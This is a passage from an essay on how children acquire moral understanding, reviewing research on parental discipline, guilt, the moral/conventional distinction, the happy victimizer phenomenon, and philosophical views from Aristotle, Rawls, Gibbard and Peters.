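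Threats should do this less well because they direct the child's attention to the wrong person. If Nadia's father shouts that she will go to bed without supper, she has much more reason to think about supper and her father than about her brother. Strong fear or anger also makes it hard for her to take in any explanation he gives. If he withdraws affection, she becomes anxious about whether he still loves her, and she may learn to avoid whatever makes him turn away. In both cases she learns a lesson about her father. The younger Joel, who wanted the apology to go to the teacher, had learned the same kind of lesson.

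But a child also learns from "he's crying because you took his truck" who was harmed, how, and that her act caused the harm. A child who felt nothing at all could use this to work out that taking a doll would be wrong for the same reason, and that picking up an abandoned truck would not be. Perhaps the information in induction helps the child understand the rule, while the feelings it causes motivate her to follow it. Hoffman thought the two belong together, since the feeling makes the information matter to the child and helps her remember it. Still, developers also use explanations to train language models, and they don't have to assume that a model is ever upset.

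### The evidence on discipline

Research from the decades after Hoffman's first studies mostly agrees with him about which kinds of discipline go with moral development. In *Contributions of Parents and Peers to Children's Moral Socialization* (1982), Gene Brody and David Shaffer counted the published associations between discipline and measures of children's moral feeling, reasoning or behaviour. Induction had 38 positive associations and 6 negative ones, power assertion had 7 positive and 32 negative, and love withdrawal had 8 positive and 11 negative. These counts treat small and large associations alike, so they show the direction of the evidence but not how much discipline matters.

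*Psychopathic Traits in Childhood* (López-Romero, Cutrín and colleagues, 2021) followed 2,266 Spanish children who were three to six years old at the start. It measured parents' warmth but not their discipline. Warmth had a correlation of 0.17 with the child's guilt a year later, so it accounted for about 3% of the differences in guilt. Fearlessness had a correlation of −0.23, or about 5%. Parents supplied all the ratings and gave themselves an average of 4.7 out of 5 for warmth. So little variation in the answers could easily have hidden a larger effect, but parents who describe both themselves and their children favourably could also have created some of the correlation.

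Even a strong association would not show which way the influence runs. Parents can reason with a child who listens, but many end up shouting at one who doesn't, so a child's behavior could lead to harsh discipline as well as result from it. The genes parents pass on could also explain some of the association. The Iowa psychologist Grazyna Kochanska has done more than most to work out the direction of influence. Kochanska and Aksan (2006), in *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation*, report that children whose mothers relied on power assertion later showed less guilt, even after allowing for how much guilt they had shown before. These children also kept rules less well, even after allowing for how defiant they were. *Parental socialization of guilt and shame in early childhood*, a study of Dutch children aged two to five, still notes that surprisingly little is known about how parents shape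 these feelings.

### Guilt in the laboratory and rules kept alone

Kochanska's evidence comes from three long-term studies of about 100 families each, in which researchers mostly watched children instead of asking their parents. To measure guilt, they staged accidents. A woman the child knows shows the child an object, says it is special, and gets the child to promise to be careful with it. The object, which the researchers have rigged, then falls apart in the child's hands. The woman expresses mild regret, waits a minute, asks what happened, and leaves the room for half a minute. She returns with an intact copy and reassures the child. The researchers score the video for signs such as looking away, bodily tension, distress, confession, apology and self-blame, and combine the scores into one measure of guilt.

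The child in this procedure has done nothing wrong. Her guilt is like Nadia's about the broken cup, so a high score is no evidence that a child understands what a moral wrong is. The score also may not measure only guilt. Kochanska and Aksan think it premature to separate guilt from shame at this age, because toddlers tend to show a mixture of unpleasant feelings after a mishap, and a child who looks away and stiffens may simply be frightened.

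In *Guilt in young children* (2002), Kochanska, Gross and colleagues staged such accidents for 106 children at 22, 33 and 45 months, twice at each age. Children who showed one sign of guilt tended to show the others, and those who showed more signs than other children at one age tended to do so at the next. Mothers' reports agreed only modestly with what the researchers saw. Most signs became weaker with age, but bodily tension increased, perhaps because older children were learning to hide what they felt.

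The researchers measured rule-keeping separately by leaving children alone with attractive toys that their mothers had forbidden, or with a boring job such as tidying up. In other sessions, children could win a prize at a game only by cheating. According to *Guilt in young children*, children who had shown more guilt broke fewer rules at 56 months. The results fitted a model in which a fearful temperament makes children more prone to guilt, and guilt keeps them from breaking rules.

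Across Kochanska's studies, correlations between the same child's scores at different ages ranged from the 0.30s to the 0.60s for guilt, rule-keeping and self-control. This is impressive consistency for toddlers, though a correlation of 0.4 leaves more than four fifths of the variation unexplained. Guilt and rule-keeping were only moderately related to each other. Some of the difference probably comes from what Kochanska and Aksan call effortful control, the ability to hold back from doing what one most wants to do, which predicted rule-keeping better than fearfulness did. A three-year-old can feel terrible about eating forbidden sweets and still eat them again the next day because they are hard to resist, while another child may leave them alone because waiting comes easily to him.

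### Fearful and fearless children

In Hoffman's theory, a child must be upset enough to take in the explanation but not so upset that she thinks only of herself. Children differ in how easily they reach that point. Kochanska reasoned that a few gentle words would be enough for a timid child, while a bold one might hardly notice them. Shouting at the bold child would not help, since by the time he reacted he would mostly be angry. Kochanska suggested that a warm relationship with his parents could give him another reason to care about their rules.

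Kochanska (1997) tested this idea in *Multiple Pathways to Conscience for Children With Different Temperaments*. She assessed 103 children and their mothers when the children were two or three, and measured conscience in 99 of the children at four and 90 at five. Gentle discipline predicted a stronger conscience at four in children who had been fearful toddlers, but made less difference for those who had been fearless. In the fearless children, a responsive mother and secure attachment (roughly, trusting her as a source of comfort) predicted conscience at both four and five. Overall, the predictions worked less well at five than at four.

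*Temperament as a moderator of pathways to conscience in children* (2000) studied the same children again, but replaced the observations of fearfulness with a physical measure, the change in how well their skin conducts electricity when something emotional happens. Kochanska and Aksan report that the same two patterns appeared. This makes it less likely that the patterns came from how researchers judged fearfulness, but it does not show whether other children would have them.

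The much larger Spanish study does not support Kochanska's account, which predicts that parental warmth matters more for more fearless children. It found that warmth mattered very slightly more for the less fearless ones (an interaction of −0.04), although López-Romero and colleagues present this result as agreeing with earlier work. An effect so small may mean very little either way. The study is also not a close test, because it used parents' ratings of hugging and closeness, whereas Kochanska observed how mothers and children dealt with each other. Still, the finding that bold and timid children need different parenting is less secure than its frequent appearance in the literature suggests.

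If Kochanska is right, her finding counts against the idea that every child has to be frightened or upset into having a conscience. She and Aksan describe toddlers who eagerly go along with what their parents want, in games and lessons as well as discipline, and who later keep rules when alone. In one study, children who had got on well with their mothers in the first two years enjoyed their company more in the third, and this enjoyment helped to predict how well the children behaved at about five. Joel might come to keep the rule against hitting because it is part of living with people he likes, but he might still have little idea of what he owes to a child he dislikes.

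### Forbidden toys

Another series of experiments studied internalisation without mentioning guilt. Elliot Aronson and J. Merrill Carlsmith, in *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior* (1963), asked 22 children of about four to compare five toys. The experimenter then forbade each child to play with the toy the child had ranked second and left the room for ten minutes. In one session he said he would be annoyed if the child played with it. In another, weeks apart, he said he would be very angry, take all his toys home and never come back. No child touched the toy either time. But after the mild threat, 8 of the 22 liked it less than before and 4 liked it more. After the severe threat, none liked it less and 14 liked it more.

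Aronson and Carlsmith explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting in a way that does not fit what one thinks. A child who leaves an attractive toy alone after a severe threat knows why he is doing so. If the threat was mild, he lacks such a good reason, and can make sense of his behaviour by deciding that the toy is not so attractive.

In *Long-Term Behavioral Effects of Cognitive Dissonance* (1965), Jonathan Freedman tested whether the effect of a mild threat would last. He told boys between about seven and ten that it was wrong to play with an expensive toy robot, and threatened some of them mildly and others severely. Several weeks later, a different experimenter let them play with whatever they liked. Among the boys who had been left alone with the robot in the first session, at least two thirds of those threatened severely now played with it, compared with only about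 a third of those threatened mildly. When Freedman had stayed in the room during the first session, the kind of threat made little difference. So a mild threat was not enough by itself, and the boys apparently also had to resist the robot when they could have got away with playing with it.

Several experiments in the following decade found similar effects. In one, by Mark Lepper in 1973, children who had obeyed a mild threat were more honest in a different game about three weeks later, which suggests that they had come to see themselves as children who keep rules. But the groups were small by current standards, and a large test has since failed to support a prediction of cognitive dissonance, the theory behind the experiments. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues asked students in 39 laboratories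 to write essays against their own opinions. The theory predicts that students who felt free to refuse would change their minds more than students under orders, but they did not. The participants were adults writing essays, so the result does not directly refute Freedman. It does make his explanation less certain, and a large modern repetition of the robot study would be more useful as a result.

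Rewards may weaken a child's own motive much as threats do. In *The Early Ontogeny of Human Cooperation and Morality*, Vaish and Tomasello describe an experiment in which 20-month-olds who had been rewarded for helping helped less once the rewards stopped, while children who had never been rewarded kept helping. Like the toy studies, this fits Hoffman's advice to use no more pressure than is needed. But Freedman's boys were not harming anyone by playing with a robot, and a boy who leaves it alone because he has decided that it is boring has not understood anything about wrongness. If he learned not to hit smaller children in the same way, he would stop behaving well once hitting one seemed fun.

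### Rawls's three stages

The American philosopher John Rawls gave guilt a larger place in moral learning. Chapter 8 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971) describes how people growing up in a just society would come to care about justice. Rawls drew on the psychology of his time to sketch a plausible course of development, but he did not test it. He divided it into three stages, each with its own form of guilt.

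In the first stage, the morality of authority, small children cannot judge whether their parents' rules are good. They follow the rules because they love and trust their parents, and they come to love their parents because their parents plainly loved them first. Rawls thought that parents should also explain the rules as far as a child can understand, and follow the rules themselves. A child who disobeys at this stage tends to share her parents' view of what she did, and wants to confess and make up with them. Rawls calls this authority guilt. If she only feared punishment, she would have no reason to confess to something her parents had not noticed.

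In the morality of association, older children learn what people expect of a good friend, team member or pupil. They begin to see a shared activity from other members' points of view, and come to trust the others when they see them doing their part. Someone who lets the group down feels association guilt. He wants to apologise and make up for the loss, accepts that the others may reproach him, and finds it harder to be angry when one of them lets the group down. If nine-year-old Nadia forgets her turn to feed the class hamster over a weekend, she may feel guilty towards her classmates even if no teacher finds out.

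In the morality of principles, people care about fairness itself, after seeing how fair institutions benefit them and those they love. They can then feel guilty about cheating a stranger they will never meet. Rawls regarded this as guilt in the strict sense, because the person explains the feeling by a principle rather than by a tie to a particular person.

Vaish and Tomasello describe the early years in a partly similar way. They use Darwall's term "second-personal" for toddlers' morality, because it concerns the particular people a toddler is dealing with. From about age three, norms that hold for everyone in a group become important to children. This is far earlier than Rawls's later stages, which suggests that the attitudes he placed in sequence may overlap.

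Rawls also thought that if a child disobeyed her parents and had no wish to confess or be reconciled, this would show that she did not love and trust them. Similarly, someone who never felt guilty towards his friends would not really have friends. In his view, a person without any sense of justice would lack ties of affection and mutual trust, and could feel anger and annoyance but not resentment or indignation. Like Strawson, he thought that a person has guilt, resentment and indignation together or has none of them.

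Rawls's claim is partly about what love is, since he thinks loving someone already involves being disposed to feel bad about wronging them. But it also seems to imply that guilt should vary with affection, and Kochanska's results only partly support this. Children in warm relationships tend to show more guilt, but so do fearful children, and a bold toddler who shows little guilt over a broken toy may be just as attached to his mother as a timid one who cries about it. Rawls could fairly reply that little guilt is not the same as none, or that a staged accident with an experimenter's toy doesn't test a child's love for his mother. His claim then depends on whether we can imagine a person who loves his friends and never minds having wronged them, which some readers will find easier than Rawls did.

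### Whether guilt is a cause or a sign

Nadia's guilt and her restraint might be connected in at least two ways. Guilt may teach her the rule by making it unpleasant to break, as Hoffman thought. Or she may feel guilty because she already accepts the rule. Malti (2016), in *Clinical-developmental model of guilt*, notes that psychologists have described guilt as expressing norms that a child has already internalised. On this second account, a child who never felt guilty would lack a sign of having learned the rule, but he might or might not be able to learn it anyway.

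In Kochanska's data, guilt at 22 to 45 months came before rule-keeping at 56 months, but this order does not establish that guilt led to the rule-keeping. Children already differed in how well they kept rules before their second birthday, so the early guilt could reflect rules that some of them had begun to accept. Fearfulness could also produce both guilt and rule-keeping, if timid children look more distressed after an accident and are more nervous about touching a forbidden toy. The model in which fear leads to guilt and guilt to rule-keeping fits the data, but that does not rule out these other explanations.

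Some of the connection between guilt and internalisation may also come from how researchers measure them. A questionnaire that Kochanska helped to develop asks mothers how far their child has internalised rules. It has items about behaving well unobserved, but also "Will spontaneously admit fault or wrongdoing" and "Eager to make amends for doing something naughty", as *Kindergarten children's attachment security, inhibitory control, and the internalization of rules* reports. Researchers also count confession as a sign of guilt in the staged accidents. Studies that use the questionnaire are bound to find that guilt and internalisation are related, because they partly define one by the other. Kochanska's observations of children alone with forbidden toys avoid this problem and are better evidence.

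Experiments show more clearly that guilt leads to repair. In *The expression of self-conscious emotions and their motivational and communicative function*, Nikolić and Hepach (2026) describe an experiment that led children aged six to ten to believe they had upset another child. These children were more likely to share stickers with that child and write a note than children who had not caused any distress. But making up for one harm is different from keeping a rule later. Nikolić and Hepach also note that nearly all the children in this research come from Western countries, and that many of the studies of toddlers had no comparison group. Children who apologise may only be doing what adults have often prompted them to do.

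A better test would be to teach a randomly chosen group of parents to use induction, then measure their children's guilt and, later, their rule-keeping. If both increased, this would be good evidence that explanations help, but it would not show that guilt was responsible. The children would also have heard many times whom they had hurt and how, so a better understanding of the rule might have increased both their guilt and their rule-keeping. To tell whether guilt mattered, researchers would have to study children who understood the explanations but did not feel guilty.

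## How children tell moral rules from other rules, and what they expect wrongdoers to feel

Nadia, who is four, knows that her preschool forbids hitting and also forbids talking while the teacher reads a story. A visitor asks her whether talking at story time would be all right if the teacher allowed it, and Nadia says yes. When the visitor asks the same about hitting, she says no, because it would still hurt. Most four-year-olds answer much as she does, so they seem to know that a teacher can't make hitting right. But when asked how a boy feels after taking another child's sweets, most four-year-olds say that he feels good. These answers are hard to reconcile with the view that children come to understand moral rules through guilt.

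### Rules that a teacher can change

The psychologist Elliot Turiel developed questions like the visitor's in the 1970s, partly to test his teacher Lawrence Kohlberg's claim that until about six, children see a wrong act as little more than an act that adults punish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Turiel suspected that much younger children already separate moral rules from conventions, and he borrowed his test from philosophers. R. M. Hare had argued that a moral judgment must apply to everyone in similar circumstances, and Alan Gewirth that nobody can escape a moral duty by appealing to an institution's practices.

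In the usual procedure, now called the moral/conventional task, a researcher tells a short story in which someone breaks a rule. The researcher then asks whether the act is permissible, how serious it is, whether it would still be wrong if an authority allowed it, and why it is wrong.

| Question | Typical answer about hitting | Typical answer about talking in class |
|---|---|---|
| Is it all right to do that? | No | No |
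| How bad is it? | Very bad | A bit bad |
| What if the teacher allowed it? | Still wrong | Then it's all right |
| Why is it wrong? | It hurts him | There's a rule against it |

Many researchers also ask whether the act would be wrong in another school or country. In an interview in *Social Domain Theory*, a four-year-old had just seen one boy hit another too hard. She said there was a rule against this, but that it would be wrong even without the rule because the boy could get hurt and start to cry. She thought being noisy would be fine if there were no rule about it.

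In *Preschool Children's Conceptions of Moral and Social Rules* (1981), Judith Smetana asked 44 children aged between two and a half and nearly five about ten transgressions shown in pictures. At every age, the children rated the moral transgressions as more serious than the conventional ones, and thought that only the moral ones would be wrong even without a rule. Researchers have since found similar answers in many countries and religious groups. According to Dahl and Srinivasan, three- and four-year-olds typically say that hitting would be wrong even if adults had permitted it. Kohlberg was therefore mistaken about young children, at least in their judgments of familiar acts.

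Children may learn to tell moral rules from conventions partly by seeing who reacts when a rule is broken. Larry Nucci and Turiel reported in 1978 that when one preschooler hurt another or took something, other children responded as well as adults, but when a child broke a school convention, the response nearly always came from an adult. A child could therefore notice that hitting makes the victim cry and protest whether or not the teacher is looking, and that talking at story time bothers only the teacher. She could then use other people's hurt and anger as evidence about the rule, even if she felt no guilt herself.

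Some findings suggest that children's answers also depend on how serious they think a transgression is and who made the rule. In a conference paper discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker chose moral and conventional transgressions that children considered equally serious, and the children did not treat the two kinds differently. In *Children's understanding of social rules and social status*, Nobes and Pawson questioned 129 children aged four to nine and found that they thought conventions invented by adults were harder to change than those invented by children. So a child who says that a rule can't be changed may be thinking about who made it.

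Still, a child who answers as Nadia does knows more than a list of forbidden acts. She can say why hitting is wrong, and her reason isn't that the teacher minds. This is part of understanding wrongness. The task does not test the rest, because nobody asks her about excuses, blame or what the child who hit someone should do next. Joel could give all the right answers and still think that the boy with the heavy bag should be sent to the corner, even though he never saw the girl he knocked over.

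### Nichols's theory: rules joined to feeling

Turiel thought that children work out for themselves why hitting is different. For example, a child who sees someone push another child off a swing knows from experience what pain is like. She compares what happened with what would have happened without the push, and concludes that people shouldn't push each other off swings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this doesn't explain why she prefers the outcome in which nobody gets hurt, or how that preference leads her to think that people *ought not* to push. Someone who felt nothing about other people's pain could make the same comparison and have no preference.

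Nichols proposed in *Norms with feeling* (2002), and later in the book *Sentimental Rules* (2004), that children distinguish moral rules from conventions because of how they feel about what the rules forbid. On this theory, children learn rules mostly from parents and other people around them, including rules against hurting people and rules against wearing pyjamas to school. They also have an emotional system that responds strongly to suffering. When a rule forbids something that upsets them anyway, they treat breaking it as serious, and as wrong even if a teacher allows it. When a rule forbids something that doesn't upset them, they treat the rule as a convention.

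In Nichols's account, a child sees moral rules as special only if she both knows the rules and feels distress at other people's suffering. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Sentimental Rules* explains that people do not regard every upsetting harm as a transgression. A child may hate watching a nurse give her brother an injection without thinking that the nurse has broken a rule. The account also predicts that a child who knew all the rules but never felt this distress would treat the rule against hitting much as she treats rules about table manners. If he is right, a child who never felt guilty could still see moral rules as special, provided that other people's pain upset her.

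Nichols tested the theory with rules about disgusting behaviour. If feeling is what matters, people should also treat a rule of etiquette as more than a convention when breaking it disgusts them. In one story, a man at a dinner party spits in his glass of water before drinking it. Nichols asked whether this would be all right if the hosts had said beforehand that anyone could spit in their food or drink. People answered more as they did about hitting than as they did about ordinary conventions, although they gave disgust rather than harm as the reason. In a second experiment, participants also filled in a questionnaire about how easily things disgust them. Those less easily disgusted thought the spitting less serious and were more likely to say that the hosts could permit it.

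Edward Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron repeated the experiment in 2009 and also asked whether Bill's behaviour had a bad effect on anyone, which Nichols had not asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 71% of their participants thought it affected the other guests, and that those who did were more likely to say it would be wrong even with the hosts' permission. In another experiment, participants filled in the disgust questionnaire two weeks before reading about the dinner. Their scores no longer predicted whether they thought the act would be wrong without a rule against it, but their beliefs about harm did. Perhaps Nichols's participants had described themselves as easily disgusted partly because they had just condemned Bill.

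This is a serious problem for the disgust experiments, since participants may have treated spitting like hitting because they thought it harmed people. But feeling may still play a part in judgments about hitting. Most people who notice that a blow hurts someone are also upset by it, so it is hard to tell whether noticing the harm or being upset affects their answer. Nichols's other main evidence, from psychopathic offenders, is therefore important to the theory.

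### Harm that an authority permits

Nearly all the harmful acts in the early studies were ones that happen in a playground, such as pulling hair. *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) points out that researchers used such examples even with imprisoned murderers. Kelly and colleagues gave harsher examples to 1,635 adults online. Each participant read about one act in two versions and said whether it was "OK". In six of the nine pairs, an authority had forbidden the act in one version but not in the other.

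| Act | OK when not forbidden | OK when forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Physical abuse of commandos in training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| A teacher spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abuse of prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

For every act, more people accepted the harm when nobody in charge had forbidden it. Many participants also thought it had been all right for a ship's officer to whip a drunken sailor 300 years ago, but not in 2004. Kelly and colleagues conclude that people's judgment of whether an act is wrong can depend on what an authority says, even when the act is harmful. To look for evidence against Nichols's theory, they also asked about people who eat parts of their dead relatives at funerals. They assumed that this would disgust participants, yet 74% accepted it in foreign cultures and 56% in northern California. On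 Nichols's theory, people should have been less willing to make an exception for other places.

These figures are weaker evidence against Turiel than they first appear. None of the nine pairs concerned an ordinary convention such as talking in class, so the study cannot show whether people think the wrongness of harming someone depends less on authority than the wrongness of breaking a convention does. Even when nobody had forbidden pulling hair, 86% did not think it was OK. Permission can also change what an act is. Commandos who join a unit knowing that it trains people roughly have more or less agreed to rough treatment, while a sergeant who carries on after his superiors have forbidden it is also disobeying orders. Someone could take this into account and still think the abuse is bad because it harms the trainees.

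The philosopher Victor Kumar argues that Turiel's claim requires only that seriousness, independence of authority and generality usually go together, as the features of a natural kind do, so exceptions don't refute it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics have disputed both the methods and the analysis in the study by Kelly and colleagues, and the question is still open. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, doubts that moral judgment is a distinctive kind of judgment at all. If it isn't, we can't use the task to find out whether someone makes moral judgments.

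People also treat some apparently harmless acts as moral wrongs. In a study published in 1993, Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias asked people in the United States and Brazil about a family who ate their dog after a car had killed it. Poorer participants were more likely to condemn such acts in the way that others condemn hitting, and social class made more difference than city. Turiel's supporters can answer that people often see a harm where the researcher sees none. Royzman, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin later suggested another explanation, which is that people find it hard to imagine a familiar rule away. People who did badly on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were more likely to say that wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong even in a culture that had agreed to allow it. So a child who says that a convention could never change may understand the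 difference between manners and morals but have trouble imagining the change.

None of these criticisms does much to weaken the four-year-old's answer about hitting. She is talking about a blow that nobody provoked or agreed to, and Dahl and Srinivasan note that most children everywhere condemn unprovoked violence, though cultures differ in how they judge force ordered by an authority.

### How the thief feels

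In 1988 Gertrud Nunner-Winkler and Beate Sodian published the first systematic study of what children think wrongdoers feel. *Happy Victimizing in Emerging Adulthood* (Gutzwiller-Helfenfinger and Latzko, 2020) describes its three experiments in detail. In the first, children aged four, six and eight heard about a child who was tempted to take another child's sweets while the owner was away. The researchers, who avoided the word "stealing", asked whether the child in the story was allowed to take the sweets, to check that the listeners knew the rule. They then said what the child did and asked how he or she felt.

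Nunner-Winkler and Sodian (2020), in *Moral Emotions and Moral Motivation Beyond Childhood*, report that 74% of four-year-olds expected the wrongdoer to feel good, compared with 40% of six-year-olds and 10% of eight-year-olds. Psychologists call this the happy victimizer phenomenon. The younger children expected a bystander who saw someone get hurt to feel sorry for the victim, so they were aware that harm upsets people. But they seemed to judge the wrongdoer's feelings only by whether he had got what he wanted.

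Small children tend to choose cheerful answers and stop at their first thought, so later researchers asked follow-up questions. William Arsenio and Rita Kramer (1992) asked whether the wrongdoer might be feeling anything else. *The Development of Moral Emotion Expectancies and the Happy Victimizer Phenomenon* (Krettenauer, Malti and Sokol, 2008) reports that 66% of six-year-olds and 88% of eight-year-olds then added an emotion of the opposite kind, such as sadness. Most four-year-olds still expected only happiness, even after the researchers pointed out that the victim was sad.

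Children might also know that other people enjoy getting away with things and still expect to feel bad themselves. Monika Keller and colleagues tested this in 2003 by asking children to imagine that they were the wrongdoer. Fewer children expected to feel good than when asked about someone else, but more than half of the five- and six-year-olds still did. *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims* describes a similar procedure, with stories about taking chocolate, pushing someone off a swing and failing to help. In 99% of their answers, children said the behaviour was not okay. Yet when they imagined having done it themselves, 42% of the emotions they named were positive and 40% negative.

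The change with age is large, but not everyone completes it. In 2006, Krettenauer and Eichler found that fewer than 10% of 13- to 19-year-olds expected no bad feelings after wrongs such as lying to get a job. Adults' answers depend heavily on the story and the answer choices. Gutzwiller-Helfenfinger and Latzko gave 285 trainee teachers the option of saying that a wrongdoer would have mixed feelings. According to Nunner-Winkler and Sodian, only 2.2% said the wrongdoer would feel only happy, while between 27% and 49%, depending on the story, condemned the act but expected the wrongdoer to feel both good and bad. Someone who keeps extra change handed over by mistake probably does have both feelings.

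### Motivation or prediction

If Joel says that the thief feels good, his answer may reveal something about Joel himself. *Assessment of Anticipated Emotions in Moral Transgressions* (2018) explains the reasoning. The thief broke a rule and got the sweets, and the emotion a child mentions shows which of these matters more to her. On this interpretation, a four-year-old who answers "happy" would know the rule but not yet care much about it. In the terms used for Joel at fifteen, she would know which acts are wrong before she was moved not to do them.

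The other interpretation is that the child is only predicting how the boy will feel. He wanted some sweets and now has them, and people are generally happy when they get what they want. Children begin to reason about desires in this way at about four, but they do not usually describe mixed feelings until about eight. On this view, a child may be wrong about how other people feel without being indifferent to stealing. A four-year-old may even predict a cheat's mood better than an adult does. Gutzwiller-Helfenfinger and Latzko mention experiments in which adults expected to feel guilty and worse after behaving unethically, but those who actually cheated felt better than those who did not.

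Research on behaviour gives some support to the first interpretation. A meta-analysis by Malti and Krettenauer combined 42 studies, which, according to *When Being Bad Feels Good*, covered more than 8,000 people aged 4 to 20. People who expected wrongdoers to feel bad behaved somewhat better. According to Nunner-Winkler and Sodian, the link was moderate for antisocial behaviour and small for helpful behaviour, and it was stronger when people said how they themselves would feel. If the question measured only how well people predict strangers' moods, we would not expect the answers to be related to behaviour. But the correlation does not show that expecting guilt keeps children from stealing. A child who often takes things and enjoys it may say that wrongdoers feel good because that is her own experience.

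However, a nine-year-old's answer about how a wrongdoer feels probably does not reveal a lasting strength of conscience. Nunner-Winkler assessed moral motivation in the same German participants at nine and eighteen, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.21. Children who seemed more morally motivated at nine seemed, if anything, slightly less so at eighteen. The scores at nine were based only on the feelings that children attributed to wrongdoers, while the later scores also took account of how participants reasoned, which may explain part of this result.

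Krettenauer and colleagues distinguish feeling guilt from working out what a wrongdoer would feel. If Nadia feels guilty as she reaches for the sweets, the guilt can stop her without any reflection. When a researcher asks her how a thief would feel, she has to work out an answer, and that expectation can guide her only if she thinks of it while deciding. The researcher's question tests her ability to work out the emotion. Nunner-Winkler and Sodian think that young children misunderstand what determines emotions, and that how well a child understands emotions may then affect her motives in real conflicts. They deny ever having thought that the phenomenon must be purely about motivation or purely about understanding. Their view is plausible, but it means we can't tell from a child's answer alone whether she lacks motivation or understanding.

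### Recognising the rule before expecting guilt

Gibbard holds that to judge an act wrong is to judge that it would be fitting for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to feel angry. Nichols argues that nobody could make this judgment without being able to judge when guilt is appropriate, and that children do not understand complex emotions such as guilt until about seven. But children pass the moral/conventional task by four, which Nichols thinks shows a basic ability to make moral judgments. If he is right, children start making moral judgments about three years before they can make the kind Gibbard describes.

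Defenders of guilt can answer that children feel it long before they can explain it or expect it in others. Nunner-Winkler and Sodian point out that babies seem to have mixed feelings when their mother returns after being briefly away, yet children take years to understand that anyone can feel two ways at once. The same may be true of guilt. Toddlers who thought they had knocked down someone's tower tried to repair it, and Dahl and Srinivasan say that both guilt and the judgment that hitting is wrong appear before the third birthday. The happy victimizer studies therefore do not show that children recognise moral rules before they feel guilty.

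This answer defends the claim that guilt helps teach children what wrongness is, but only by showing that guilt comes early enough. It does little to support Gibbard's definition, which requires a thought about when guilt is fitting. A two-year-old could feel guilt without being able to have that thought, just as one can feel hungry without being able to think about when hunger makes sense.

Gibbard has a better reply: the happy victimizer question is about what the thief *does* feel, while his definition is about what the thief *ought* to feel. Nadia might say that the thief is happy and also that he shouldn't be. One task in the 1988 study came closer to testing what children think a thief ought to feel. Children heard about two thieves who had each stolen a toy car, one happy to have it and one sorry to have taken it, and said whether one was worse. Nunner-Winkler and Sodian later remarked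 that even young children know a remorseful wrongdoer is better than a joyful one. But a child may judge the sorry thief better because he seems less likely to steal again, so her answer doesn't show that she thinks guilt fits what he did.

Gibbard's definition also mentions other people's anger, which Nichols leaves out of his argument. A four-year-old may have only a vague idea of guilt but know that a child who loses his sweets will be cross, and perhaps that he has good reason to be. If she can think that his anger is fair, she has half of what Gibbard requires. This would fit the view that children learn about wrongs from victims before they learn from their own consciences.

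The philosopher Justin D'Arms defends a theory like Gibbard's more boldly. According to Nichols's reply in *Sentiment, intention, and disagreement*, D'Arms holds that young children lack moral concepts, even though they can use some moral language. This is hard to accept if it means that a girl who says hitting would be wrong even with the teacher's permission, because it hurts, is not making a moral judgment at all. It is more plausible that she has only part of the concept. She knows that the wrong doesn't depend on the teacher and that it has to do with the victim, but she may not yet see that the boy who took the sweets now owes their owner something. If asked what he should do, she will probably say that he should apologize, but she may only be repeating what adults have taught her.

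## Blame, apology and repeated moral phrases in a child's education

Joel, who is four, kicks over a tower that Maya is building. The teacher tells him to say sorry, and he says it while looking at the teacher. We can be sure only that he has learned that saying the word ends the trouble, but many adults who now apologise sincerely began this way.

Aristotle thought that saying the right words does not prove that a person has knowledge. In Book 7 of his *Nicomachean Ethics*, he asks how people can do what they know to be wrong. He compares someone overcome by anger or desire to a drunk reciting verses by the philosopher Empedocles. He also observes that "learners string words together before they understand their meaning". In another translation, what a person learns "must become part of oneself", which takes time. He adds that people who act against their better judgment repeat moral words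 as actors do.

These comparisons describe different faults. A beginner doesn't yet understand the words. A drunk may have understood them before he drank, and will again when he is sober. An actor understands the words but doesn't mean them. Joel at four may well be a beginner. At fifteen, when he can explain why shoving is wrong and then shoves a smaller boy off a seat, he is more like the actor.

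### Habit before reasons

The British philosopher of education R. S. Peters raised a similar puzzle about moral education as a whole. He wanted children to grow into people who follow moral rules because they see the point of them, and who would revise a rule if they found a good reason to. Small children can't follow most of these reasons, so adults have to start with habits. But people usually act from habit without thinking about reasons. Peters pictured reason as a palace that children can reach only through "the courtyard of Habit and Tradition", and called this the paradox of moral education. It is hard to see how acting from habit leads to acting for reasons, though this isn't a contradiction, as Harðarson (2021) points out in *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke's Second Perfection*.

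Harðarson finds an answer in John Locke, who thought that the most pressing discomfort or desire normally decides what we do, and that we can act on our own judgment only if we can hold off long enough to think. Locke believed that children learn to hold off through practice, at first by giving way to an adult's reasons, and that a child who never did so would hardly listen to his own reasons later. He also wanted children to care about praise and disgrace, because this concern would influence them when their parents were away. He regarded it only as a stock onto which parents could later graft true morality.

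If Locke is right, it matters a lot which habit the teacher is giving Joel. He practises restraint if she gets him to stop, look at Maya and think before he speaks, but if she only wants the word, he practises saying it quickly.

Vigani, in *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, denies that there is a paradox. Aristotle says people need teachers to acquire good habits, but they would need only enforcers if forming a habit were mindless. Vigani's main example is saying "please" and "thank you", which looks as automatic as any good habit, and she argues that the usual way of teaching it encourages children to reflect. "Sorry" is a harder case, because a child who thanks his aunt for a dull present has been polite even if he isn't grateful, whereas an apology without regret is incomplete.

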